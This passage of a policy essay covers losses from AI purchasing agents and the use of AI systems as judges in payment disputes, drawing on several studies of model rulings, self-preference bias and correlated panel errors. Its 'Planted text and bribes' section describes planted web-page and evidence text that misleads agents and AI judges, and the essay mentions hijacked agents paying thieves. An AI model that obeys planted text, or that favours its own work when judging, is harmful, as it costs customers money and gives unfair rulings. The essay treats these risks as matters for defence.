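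A payment by a hijacked agent is harder to classify. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief obtained the customer's card details by fraud. If planted text tricks the agent into paying a thief, the agent has the details but the thief never obtains them. The customer would argue that she never authorised the thief, and the bank would argue that she authorised the agent. Goodwin considers the allocation of losses between banks and customers largely settled, but Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Hijacked agents seem a likely subject of that litigation.

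Banks are trying to settle the matter by contract. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). *Bankerna* (Colliander 2026) reports that several of the largest American banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. JPMorgan has gone further by blocking outside agents that try to log in with customers' details, according to *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong 2026).

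These terms may change less than they seem to. Consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so if a payment by a hijacked agent is unauthorised under Regulation E, a bank's terms cannot make it authorised. For an agent that merely overspends, the new terms mostly restate what is probably already the law.

### Signed mandates and the card networks

The bank usually doesn't know what the customer told her agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that this problem came up at a banking conference in November, where an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

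Google's AP2 would give the bank two signed records to check, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The Intent Mandate contains the customer's instruction, such as to buy a recipe app for up to $20. The Cart Mandate confirms either that she approved the purchase or that the agent made it within her limits. If the two match, the merchant has good evidence against a chargeback.

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a family that gives its agent $5,000 for a holiday. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. A mandate that included the dates would catch the flight error, but probably not the problems with the hotel or the bags. Wagman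 suggests instructions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which limit the damage from whatever the user forgot to specify.

Some products avoid the problem by requiring a person to approve each purchase, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet did when it launched in November 2026. That gives the merchant strong evidence of consent, but it doesn't help a customer who approves a holiday from her phone without noticing the flight dates. Wagman expects the requirement to disappear as people give agents more freedom.

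The card networks have started to require better records. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let agents make payments to register with it, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction, and preserve the details of each transaction. Mastercard can link a payment token to a particular agent, a customer's account and the permission that customer gave. FBT Gibbons' *Agentic Commerce Series* (2026) suggests that network rules like these, although no legislature wrote them, may already be the most important law governing purchases by agents.

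These rules should make it easier to find out what an agent was allowed to do, but they don't settle who pays if the agent obeyed every limit and still chose badly. In Goodwin's example, a plane ticket meets every condition the passenger set but is useless in practice, because the passenger has only an hour between flights to clear customs and check the bags again. The company behind the agent can avoid the network's fines by following its rules and can still face a claim from the passenger.

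Wagman would assign such losses in advance to whoever could have prevented them most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chip cards and made whichever side had not adopted the technology pay for certain kinds of fraud. The agent's provider could probably have prevented the missed connection most cheaply, because it could add a check on connection times once for all its users. Wagman doubts that the industry will agree on this by itself, because every company writing the standards would prefer somebody else to pay.

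### When nobody proves anything

Many $60 disputes will have no mandate, no useful log and nobody willing to pay for an investigation. The adjudicator can then refund the customer, release the payment to the merchant or split the money.

Suppose 100 customers make such complaints, and 60 of them are right. Refunding everyone gives $2,400 to customers who don't deserve it. Releasing every payment leaves merchants with $3,600 that they should have returned. Splitting each payment sends $30 to the wrong side every time, or $3,000 in all. Now suppose that word of the easy refunds gets around and 50 more people make false complaints:

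| Default | Money on the wrong side, 100 complaints | The same, with 50 more false complaints | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $2,400 | $5,400 | Customers, including dishonest ones |
| Release | $3,600 | $3,600 | Merchants, including dishonest ones |
| Split | $3,000 | $4,500 | Whichever side has the worse case |

Refunds were the best default for the original complaints, but adding 21 false complaints would have been enough to make refunds worse than releasing the money. AI agents could easily file that many, since an agent that can buy an app can also fill in a complaint form. Goodwin warns that customers who regret a purchase already have a reason to claim they didn't get what they agreed to, and that merchants with too many chargebacks may lose the ability to take cards.

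Releasing the money to the merchant can also be abused, which the table doesn't show. If merchants always keep the payment when evidence is missing, they have a reason not to keep evidence, and to write pages that steer agents towards the $60 plan. A split still encourages both kinds of dishonesty, but less strongly, and it never sends more than half the money to the wrong side. That makes it more attractive for the $580 flour order, where losing everything could hurt a small business more than twice as much as losing half.

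All three defaults divide the loss between the customer and the merchant, even though the merchant may only have sold what the agent ordered. It would be fairer for the company behind the agent to pay the refund if it can't produce the instruction and a record of the purchase. If it can produce them, the customer would have to explain what the agent got wrong. The company could limit abuse by giving each account only one or two such refunds a year before asking for evidence. A false claimant would then gain at most $120, and the company could avoid most of the cost by keeping its logs.

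None of these defaults helps a stranger, who has no payment to recover. If nobody proves why the agent removed a person from the gym's waitlist, that person bears the loss.

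## How well AI systems decide disputes

An AI judge, meaning an AI system that proposes or issues the decision in a dispute, also needs a way to handle claims that neither side can prove. In one such case, a customer of Lemon, the cryptocurrency exchange that sends some complaints to Kleros's paid jurors, disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon had no authentication record linking the customer to the payment. When researchers gave the case to two versions of Anthropic's model Claude, the older one ruled for the customer and the newer one for Lemon.

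### Ninety-nine complaints against Lemon

Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean describe the test in a July 2026 article on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog. They took 99 claims from Lemon and gave each model the same instructions and the same decision rules that Kleros's human jurors had used.

| Model | Ruled for the customer | Ruled for the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
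| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Opus 4.8 agreed with Opus 4.7 on 88 claims. Of the other 11, it decided ten for the company that Opus 4.7 had decided for the customer, and one for the customer that Opus 4.7 had decided for the company. The article doesn't give the number of customers the human jurors ruled for, but reports that it was closer to 14 than to three. The jurors must therefore have ruled for at least nine customers, more than ChatGPT or Opus 4.8 did.

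Ast, George and Dean don't report running the same version twice, so chance may explain some of the 11 changes. But chance should move about as many rulings towards customers as away from them, and would produce a ten-to-one split, or one more uneven, only about once in 85 tests.

The models' written reasons suggest that the main change was in the burden of proof. Opus 4.7 treated the dormant card as strong initial evidence of fraud, which Lemon had failed to answer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. It judged that the payment looked more like the result of a data breach at another company than of a failure by Lemon.

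Either approach can be reasonable. Regulation E puts the burden of proof on American banks, while in most civil claims the claimant bears it. A forum should put its choice in the model's instructions, so that a software update doesn't change it. Opus 4.8 also tended to read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour, which is harder to defend. Many legal systems, including that of Argentina, where Lemon began, read ambiguous terms in consumer contracts in the consumer's favour.

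Kleros, whose employees wrote the article, benefits if companies distrust a single AI judge, and the article doesn't explain how they chose the 99 claims. The test is good evidence that the choice of model can change who wins, but it doesn't show which model was right.

### How much agreement is luck

Agreement on 88 of 99 claims, or 88.9 per cent, sounds high. But both versions of Claude ruled for the company most of the time, so they would often have agreed even if they had handed out the same numbers of wins at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

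kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By chance, the two versions of Claude would both pick the company 81.5 per cent of the time (85/99 × 94/99) and both pick the customer 0.7 per cent of the time (14/99 × 5/99). Chance agreement is therefore about 82.2 per cent, and kappa is about 0.37.

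Opus 4.7 agreed with Opus 4.8 in 88 of the 99 cases. A rule of always choosing the company would have agreed with Opus 4.8 in 94, but the rule's kappa would be zero because chance alone predicts that much agreement.

A few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when one outcome is rare, so the counts are useful too. Of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7, only four also won under Opus 4.8. A customer with a plausible claim would care much more about this than about the 84 claims both versions rejected.

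### Matching UMA's results

Wen and colleagues tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket bets that had been settled through UMA, a system in which token holders can vote on contested claims. They told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's decision in 232 cases, or 89.58 per cent.

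| Model | Matched UMA | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

A model can be consistent without being accurate. In 223 cases, the search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer three times, but it matched UMA's answer in only 185, so in at least 38 cases it must have repeated an answer that differed from UMA's.

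Later information could easily have leaked into the test. Wen and colleagues report telling the models not to use it, but they describe no filter to block it. A model that found a news report of the result could match UMA's decision without judging the dispute itself. Even before a decision, Polymarket's prices show what traders expect, so a model could copy them. A better test would use disputes that are still open, or give the models a fixed set of documents.

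The study also doesn't report how many bets ended in "No". If UMA and DeepSeek had each answered "No" half the time, their kappa would be 0.79, but if each had done so in 90 per cent of cases, it would be only 0.42.

UMA's result is a reasonable standard for judging a model's answer when the bet is on who won a football match, and sports made up nearly a third of all the disputed events. It is a poor standard for the bet on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy wore a suit, where a model that answered "Yes" would have counted as wrong even though many people who saw the same photographs agreed with it. Scoring disputes about facts separately from disputes about meaning would be more useful.

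Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a bet's rules whether anyone would dispute it. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for chance. This is discouraging for plans to have software find ambiguities in instructions such as "the usual flour" before an agent acts on them. However, many Polymarket disputes arise from later events that nobody could have predicted from the rules.

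### Models and professional judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o a fictional war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges.

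*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time. This is better evidence of accuracy than the Lemon and UMA tests because researchers had designed the case and knew which result the law supported.

Posner and Saran's study covers only one kind of case, with agreed facts and a clear legal question. They acknowledge that when the law sets a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the expected result may be using discretion that the law allows. An AI judge that decides cases as GPT-5 did might be excellent at deciding whether a purchase exceeded $600 but less good at deciding what a baker would consider "usual".

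How a question is worded can also affect a model's answer. The law professor Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each worded 2,000 different ways, and the answers varied. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report that some studies rated models highly compared with human mediators for their choice of tactics and wording, but others found that general-purpose models performed poorly.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

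The AAA offers an AI arbitrator for real disputes, and a human arbitrator approves each award. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the launch on 3 November 2025. The service initially covered construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* reports that the AAA trained the model on more than 1,500 construction awards. The AAA has since extended the service to commercial cases.

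Both sides must agree to use the AI system, and the claimant pays $2,500. Each side submits its arguments and documents, then checks the AI's summaries of them. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's list. It identifies and analyses the key issues, the arbitrator reviews that work, and the AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it.

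The AAA's current page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes the software as mainly "an analytical and summarizing tool". Under the AAA's rules, however, the parties consent to have it "make a preliminary decision". The rules' description is more informative, because a finished draft may influence a busy arbitrator who would otherwise have decided differently. The parties can't check whether this happened, because they see neither the draft nor the AI's analysis of the issues.

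The AAA could measure how much the AI's draft influences arbitrators by having some of them write down a result before they see it, and then comparing their awards with those of arbitrators who see the draft first. The share of drafts that arbitrators change would not be enough, because a figure of 1 per cent might mean that the AI is very accurate or that the arbitrators are not checking.

So far the AAA's published results concern time and money. Its page advertises cases that finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost 35 to 45 per cent less, but doesn't give the number of cases or any measure of accuracy. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the AAA published three weeks before the launch, gives the same figure for speed and attributes it to "early testing". Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports a larger saving,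 which the AAA says could cut cases from 60–75 days to 30–45. Parties who used all the time the rules allow would need more than nine weeks.

The $2,500 price is too high for most disputes over an AI agent's purchases. It is more than four times what the bakery's owner paid for her flour. According to Bloomberg Government, the AAA expects to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes. It would presumably have to charge much less for those.

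### Whether a court must enforce the ruling

Horton's work on robot arbitration raises the question of whether American courts would have to enforce an award issued by software alone. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't define "arbitrator", but Congress probably had people in mind when it passed the Act in 1925. The Act lets courts annul awards for arbitrators' corruption or misbehaviour, grounds that don't fit software well. However, the Supreme Court has often said that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. If two businesses clearly chose an AI judge, a court might hold them to that choice.

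If the Act doesn't apply, the ruling could still bind the parties as an ordinary contract, just as two companies can agree to accept a surveyor's valuation. But the winner might then have to sue for breach, which would make little sense for $580. Other countries are stricter; French law, for example, allows only humans to arbitrate domestic cases. Enforcement matters much less if the platform holds the disputed money.

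A human signature helps only if the person has made the decision. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes a Canadian case in which a care provider and its association sought about 1.2 million Canadian dollars. The arbitrator rejected the claim because they had missed a 90-day deadline. The cases and legal writing central to his reasoning did not exist, and the evidence suggested that AI had invented them. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled the award. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court held he had "delegated part of his decision-making power".

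The court did not ban arbitrators from using AI. The arbitrator's use of it would not have been enough to annul the award if he had checked the sources himself or if the false ones had been unimportant. The ruling gives arbitrators a good reason to check citations, but it would be harder to apply to an arbitrator who only glances at a fluent draft with real citations before signing it, because the losing side would have no invented case to point to.

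### Cost, consistency and reasons

The case for AI judges is strongest for claims too small to justify paying a person to decide them carefully. When Sun and colleagues ran tests on 100 marketplace disputes, one AI juror used about 29,000 tokens per case. Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers usually charge. At $1 per million tokens, each case would cost about three cents, compared with $75 for half an hour of a human arbitrator's time at $150 an hour.

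A low price does little good if an AI system's rulings are bad, but some of the savings could pay for people to rehear a random sample of cases.

Supporters also argue that software is consistent. It doesn't get tired, and Posner and Saran's results suggest that a model may ignore a sympathetic story that would sway a human judge. The counterargument is that a consistent system can repeat one mistake in every case. Suppose a platform that decides 100,000 claims of $60 switches from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and its decisions change as much as they did in the Lemon test. About 9,000 fewer customers would win, and the company would keep about $545,000 more. A human arbitrator who became stricter would affect far fewer people.

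An AI judge can also give reasons for every ruling at almost no extra cost. Those reasons may not be what produced the result, and they can cite cases that don't exist, as the Quebec award shows. They are still more useful than a bare "Claim denied". Ast and his colleagues noticed the change in the burden of proof by reading the models' reasons, and a customer given the same reasons would know what to challenge.

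*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) argues for Arbitrus.ai, an AI arbitration system. The system's developers wrote the paper, so they have a commercial interest in its conclusion. A buyer should ask for results on past disputes that the developers had not seen, and for separate error rates for each side.

### Who chooses the model

A company that knows which model favours it has a reason to name that model in its contracts. Ast, George and Dean compare this with the long-standing problem of choosing human arbitrators. They suggest keeping lists of approved models, disclosing the exact version, letting parties object, and using panels of several models.

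Disclosure seems the easiest place to start. The AAA's rules require the human arbitrator to reveal anything that might cast doubt on their impartiality, but contain no matching duty to identify the model that wrote the draft. If a platform named its model and published the instructions, a consumer group could run old cases through the same system and check whether it favoured the company.

But disclosure also makes it easier to rehearse. A company could write its defence in 1,000 ways, submit each version to the model and file the one that won most often. The AAA already sells a milder form of rehearsal, a Resolution Simulator that gives one party a non-binding decision on its case. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* stresses that the simulator is separate from the arbitration service. To limit the advantage, a platform could have the model decide each case from several neutral rewrites of both sides'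 arguments, and send the case to a person if the decisions differed.

Panels of AI models help less than one might expect because, as with human arbitrators, a panel can't average out a tendency that its members share. A majority of the three models in the Lemon test would have ruled for between four and seven of the 99 customers, still fewer than the human jurors did. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok unanimously acquitted a teenager of robbery, although the judge in the real case had found him guilty. One mock trial can't show whether the models or the judge were right, even though the models were unanimous.

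Sun and colleagues found that replacing one AI juror with a discussion among 17 raised agreement with the human verdict from 67.3 to 70.2 per cent. Adding written guidelines from earlier cases raised it to 72.5 per cent, so the guidelines helped almost as much as the 16 extra jurors. The full system used about 17 times as many tokens as the single juror, but it might still cost only 50 cents a case, which a platform could reasonably pay.

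Even if a contract names the model version that will decide disputes, the platform will eventually have to switch because developers retire old models. Before switching, it should run the new version on past claims and have a person read every case in which the winner changes. At half an hour each, reading the 11 changed claims in the Lemon test would take less than six hours.

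## When AI systems judge the conduct of AI systems

The models in the Lemon test judged claims against a cryptocurrency exchange, so they had no obvious tie to either side. But if the bakery's owner complains about her purchasing agent, an AI judge might run on the same model as the agent. Several companies are nevertheless building forums where AI systems would decide such complaints.

### Internet Court, ADRP and evaluator agents

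Internet Court is an open standard for resolving disputes over deals between AI agents without requiring a human judge. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that 27 companies launched it on 10 July 2026, led by the GenLayer Foundation and including the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. The outlet discloses a business connection with somebody in the article. Internet Court links existing systems for identifying agents, negotiating, paying and holding money in escrow. It handles disputes through GenLayer, which supplies the AI judges, and through Kleros and UMA.

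In GenLayer, computers called validators each use an AI model to decide cases. Suppose the bakery's contract releases the payment only if the wholesaler sends "the usual flour". According to GenLayer, one validator, the leader, examines the case and proposes a result, such as a refund. The other validators examine it independently and submit encrypted votes, so they can't copy one another. If a majority accepts the leader's result, it stands unless somebody appeals within a set period.

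An appellant must post a bond and may lose it if the appeal fails. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators join the original ones and first decide whether the case should be reconsidered. If so, a new leader proposes a result and the whole group reviews it. The group can double in each further round, up to 1,500 validators, according to the podcast Unchained. Keeping the original validators makes the appeal less independent than one heard by an entirely new panel, although GenLayer elsewhere calls the larger set "fresh".

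Internet Court shows little sign yet of real use. Instructions that Heurist published in March 2026 place its contracts on Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no real value. Unchained's summary refers to GenLayer's own launch as upcoming. The July announcement doesn't give the number of disputes decided, so nobody can yet judge Internet Court by its rulings.

Under ADRP, which is still only a proposal, Stone would have a randomly drawn AI panel decide disputes over transactions of up to $1,000 within four hours, and human arbitrators decide larger ones. The first version would cover only American businesses. If the bakery's owner lost her $580 claim, she would have 12 hours to appeal, at a cost of $87. A panel of five from a different part of the approved list, apparently also AI systems for a claim of this size, would then make the final decision.

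Evaluator agents are closer to everyday use. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on Virtuals Protocol, a platform where AI agents trade with one another. Two agents sign their terms, the payment and the finished work go into escrow, and an evaluator agent checks the work against the terms. The system then releases the payment or returns it. The evaluator makes a decision on every job, including those nobody would have complained about. A draft standard from March 2026, ERC-8183, would let other platforms use the same three roles of client, provider and evaluator. Its proposers claim to have seen more than $3 million in transactions between agents on Virtuals without escrow or verification, but nobody has audited that figure.

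In October 2026, Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the payments company Circle, outlined a plan to combine AI jurors with human arbitrators. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* notes that Allaire did not say the plan was live.

### Judges that would have made the same mistake

People normally expect a judge to have no tie to the accused. But many AI models come from the same few developers, are trained on much of the same text and behave similarly. An AI judge may therefore overlook or excuse a fault that it shares with the agent it is judging. Whether these similarities lead to bad rulings is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how similar the models are.

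Suppose the bakery's agent bought the 11 per cent flour because its model treats any bread flour as "the usual flour". The owner argues that a competent agent would have asked her first. The judge is a second copy of the same model. If that model accepts the substitute in 95 of 100 replays, the judge will probably find the purchase reasonable. If it accepts the substitute in only four, the judge would usually have asked the owner itself and may well recognise the mistake. Using the same model as judge is therefore most dangerous when a fault is consistent, and consistent faults also affect the most customers.

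*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) measured how far models favour their own work. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Answer quality cannot explain the gap, because all eight models ranked the same answers. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

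The average gap was 1.26 places without scoring criteria and 1.22 with five, so a checklist may not make an AI judge much fairer. Showing the models' names reduced the gap by only 0.09 places, which suggests that judges respond mainly to features of the text, such as style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias judges in both directions, so it is still sensible to remove names from the evidence, although this will not hide a familiar writing style.

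Ranking eight answers is also different from deciding whether one agent was at fault. When the models scored each answer from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other models did, yet it ranked them above 94 per cent of their competitors. Terra may simply score strictly. In a second test, on 200 simulated consultations with patients, models favoured their own work by about 0.6 places in the rankings, and some of the bias remained in their scores after the researchers adjusted for strictness. The researchers compared each model's judgments only with those of other models, so the results do not show whose judgment a doctor would have shared.

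There is some evidence that a model can recognise the kind of mistake it makes itself. Claude Mythos 5 rarely recognised during its attack that the systems it was attacking were real, but fresh copies that saw only the tool results usually did. A judge that reads the agent's whole reasoning trace might be easier to mislead.

If the judge is a different model from the same maker as the agent, the two may have learned from the same examples of when an assistant should ask a question. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models from 2024 in 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers, yet each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict, and allowing for this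 reduced the estimated bias by 61 per cent. Much of the bias may therefore come from familiarity, though the analysis can't prove it.

Choosing a judge from a different maker than the agent's reduces the overlap in their errors, but a good deal of it remains. Both may have learned from the same recipe websites, for example, that one bread flour is as good as another. Researchers measure this overlap by the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, the average correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in their training, and an average of 0.24 between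 different models.

When an AI judge accepts an agent's mistake, the remedy depends on whether the judge is biased towards its own reasoning or unable to recognise the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish the two. Researchers take questions that a model answered wrongly and compare how often it prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If the rates are equal, the model is bad at judging those questions rather than biased towards itself. In the flour dispute, a forum could deal with a biased judge by choosing another model. If the judge can't recognise why protein matters, another model may have the same gap, and the owner would do better with a baker's statement.

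In Stone's imaginary hotel case, an AI panel calls the agent's choice of Portland, Maine, reasonable. It may have been, but a panel of models that would all have picked Maine would have reached the same conclusion, so nobody could tell from that ruling alone whether the choice was reasonable. Stone would also require later arbitrators to cite earlier rulings on similar orders or explain why they differ, which could spread an early mistake to many other cases.

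### What a panel's vote is worth

GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and all of them decide independently, a larger panel is more likely to be right. With five judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

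The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five judges are right.

Now suppose that in half of all cases the judges share one judgment, perhaps because they learned it from the same text. That judgment is still right 70 per cent of the time, however many judges repeat it. These cases contribute 35 percentage points to the panel's accuracy. The other half can contribute at most 50, so no panel can be right more than 85 per cent of the time.

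| Judges on the panel | Majority is right if all judge independently | Majority is right if they share one judgment half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 21 | 97% | 84% |
| 1,500 | Almost 100% | 85% |

Shared judgments also make unanimity misleading. A unanimous vote by five independent judges would be right about 99 per cent of the time, but with the shared judgments it would be right only 74 per cent of the time. On a panel of 1,500, almost every unanimous vote would be a shared judgment, so a unanimous ruling would be no more reliable than one judge's. Appealing against it to an even larger panel of the same kind would waste the claimant's bond.

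In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested the theorem on nine models from seven makers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

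Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel's votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. Most of Kohli's models are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, from September 2026, found a similar problem in a panel of ten judges, whose votes were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

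Drawing judges from different model families helps only modestly. By the same formula, with the correlations in *SynthAVE*, five judges from one family would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes, and five from different families to about 2.1.

Results differ on whether a panel does better than its best single model. Kohli's panel only matched its best member on the first set of sentences, and on another set it scored 77.7 per cent while the best single model scored 84.2. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. A forum should therefore compare its panel with its best single model on the kind of dispute it handles before paying for the extra votes.

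### Planted text and bribes

An agent's log may contain the text that misled the agent. If the wholesaler's page included a note to AI agents that the substitute was the customer's usual brand, the AI judge will read that note too and may be misled for the same reason. A dishonest party could also put text meant to mislead the judge into its evidence, or on a web page that GenLayer's validators consult. A forum can reduce this risk by saving web pages when a dispute begins, separating evidence from the judge's instructions, and sending any case with suspicious text to a person.

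Evidence that contains no planted instructions can also sway AI judges. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers still received high scores after researchers matched them with unrelated questions. The order of the evidence can matter even more. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, judges picked a different winner in 55 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Newer models may be more consistent, but a forum can easily check by running each case in both orders, and a person should decide any case in which the ruling changes.

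Someone who wanted to corrupt an AI judge's ruling would normally have to pay or hack whoever runs it. An evaluator agent is the easiest target because it may decide alone whether money is transferred, and Mao and colleagues identify a compromised evaluator as a new kind of weakness. Stone acknowledges that four arbitrators acting together could control a panel of five. Random selection makes this harder. If one operator ran 40 per cent of a long list of arbitrators, random selection would give it at least four of the five seats on about 9 per cent of panels, and a simple majority on about 32 per cent.

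Stone suggests mixing operators, countries and model providers, and watching for pairs of arbitrators whose rulings match too often. An unusually high rate of agreement would justify an investigation but would not prove a conspiracy, because similar models also agree without any contact between their operators. Whether the cause was a conspiracy or similar models, the losing party would have had fewer independent judges than the panel's size suggested.

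### Whether people should decide instead

People judge other people all the time, although they share plenty of prejudices. Defenders of AI judges can fairly say this to anyone who would reject every AI judge because it resembles the accused. But Kohli's figures suggest that the overlap is smaller among people. Across three sets of questions, the human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison is tilted in people's favour, because a majority of people also set the correct answers. The defence also doesn't cover a judge that is a copy of the agent, since the closest human equivalent would be asking somebody to rule on their own decision.

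Another reply is that people could not keep up. David Riudor, who runs the GenLayer Foundation, told The Sociable that agents "will disagree at machine speed", and the article says the average American civil dispute takes 344 days. Speed is not a very strong reason, since a disagreement that arises in a second can usually wait a week if the money is in escrow. The number of disputes is a much better reason, because if 100,000 customers each claimed $60, half an hour of an arbitrator's time per claim would cost $7.5 million, more than the $6 million in dispute.

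Supporters also point to appeals heard by humans, which only some forums offer. Circle's plan includes human arbitrators, but a GenLayer appeal brings in more AI validators, and ADRP apparently doesn't involve humans in disputes under $1,000.

Human review is useful only if reviewers correct bad rulings. The Quebec award with its invented sources shows that a human signature doesn't guarantee this, but one case can't show how often reviewers miss mistakes. A forum could measure that by adding 50 drafts with known mistakes to its reviewers' usual work without telling them. If they corrected only ten, the forum would know that four out of five such drafts were getting through uncorrected.

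A changed ruling may also be no better than the original. Awuni and colleagues had two trained researchers independently compare 400 pairs of answers, and the two agreed on only 266. Reviewers who changed a third of an AI judge's rulings might be correcting errors, or they might just disagree with it as often as they would with each other. The drafts with known mistakes are more informative because the forum already has the right answer.

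### Comparing the safeguards

The costs below assume 100,000 claims a year and arbitrators who charge $150 an hour, except that a careful rehearing costs $200.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude models from the maker of the respondent's model | Judges that favour their own or their maker's work | Mistakes that all makers' models share | Little money, but the forum may lose its best judge |
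| Disclose the exact model version and instructions | Parties can find ties, and outsiders can rerun cases | Any bias that nobody checks for; companies can also rehearse more easily | Almost nothing |
| Test the judge on planted cases | Faults that the judge excuses or misses | Faults that the testers did not think of | About $18,000 for 120 cases that take an hour each to write |
| Have people rehear a random sample | Shared mistakes, even in unanimous rulings | Bad rulings outside the sample | $100,000 for 500 cases |
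| Limit AI judges to small claims | A large loss from one bad ruling | The same small mistake in thousands of cases | Human arbitrators for every larger claim |
| Give the loser a right to a human | Shared mistakes, if the person really reconsiders the case | People who don't know about the right or don't use it | $375,000 if 5 per cent ask for half an hour |

An obvious first step is to exclude the respondent's models from judging the dispute. The forum needs to know who made the model as well as who sold the agent, because a small firm may sell an agent under its own name while renting the model from a developer. If the opposing side also used an agent to make the deal, that agent's model should be excluded too. These exclusions could leave few capable judges if two or three makers supply most of the capable models. If no capable independent model is left, it would be better to use a capable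 one, disclose its connection to a party and have a person review its ruling than to use a model that judges poorly.

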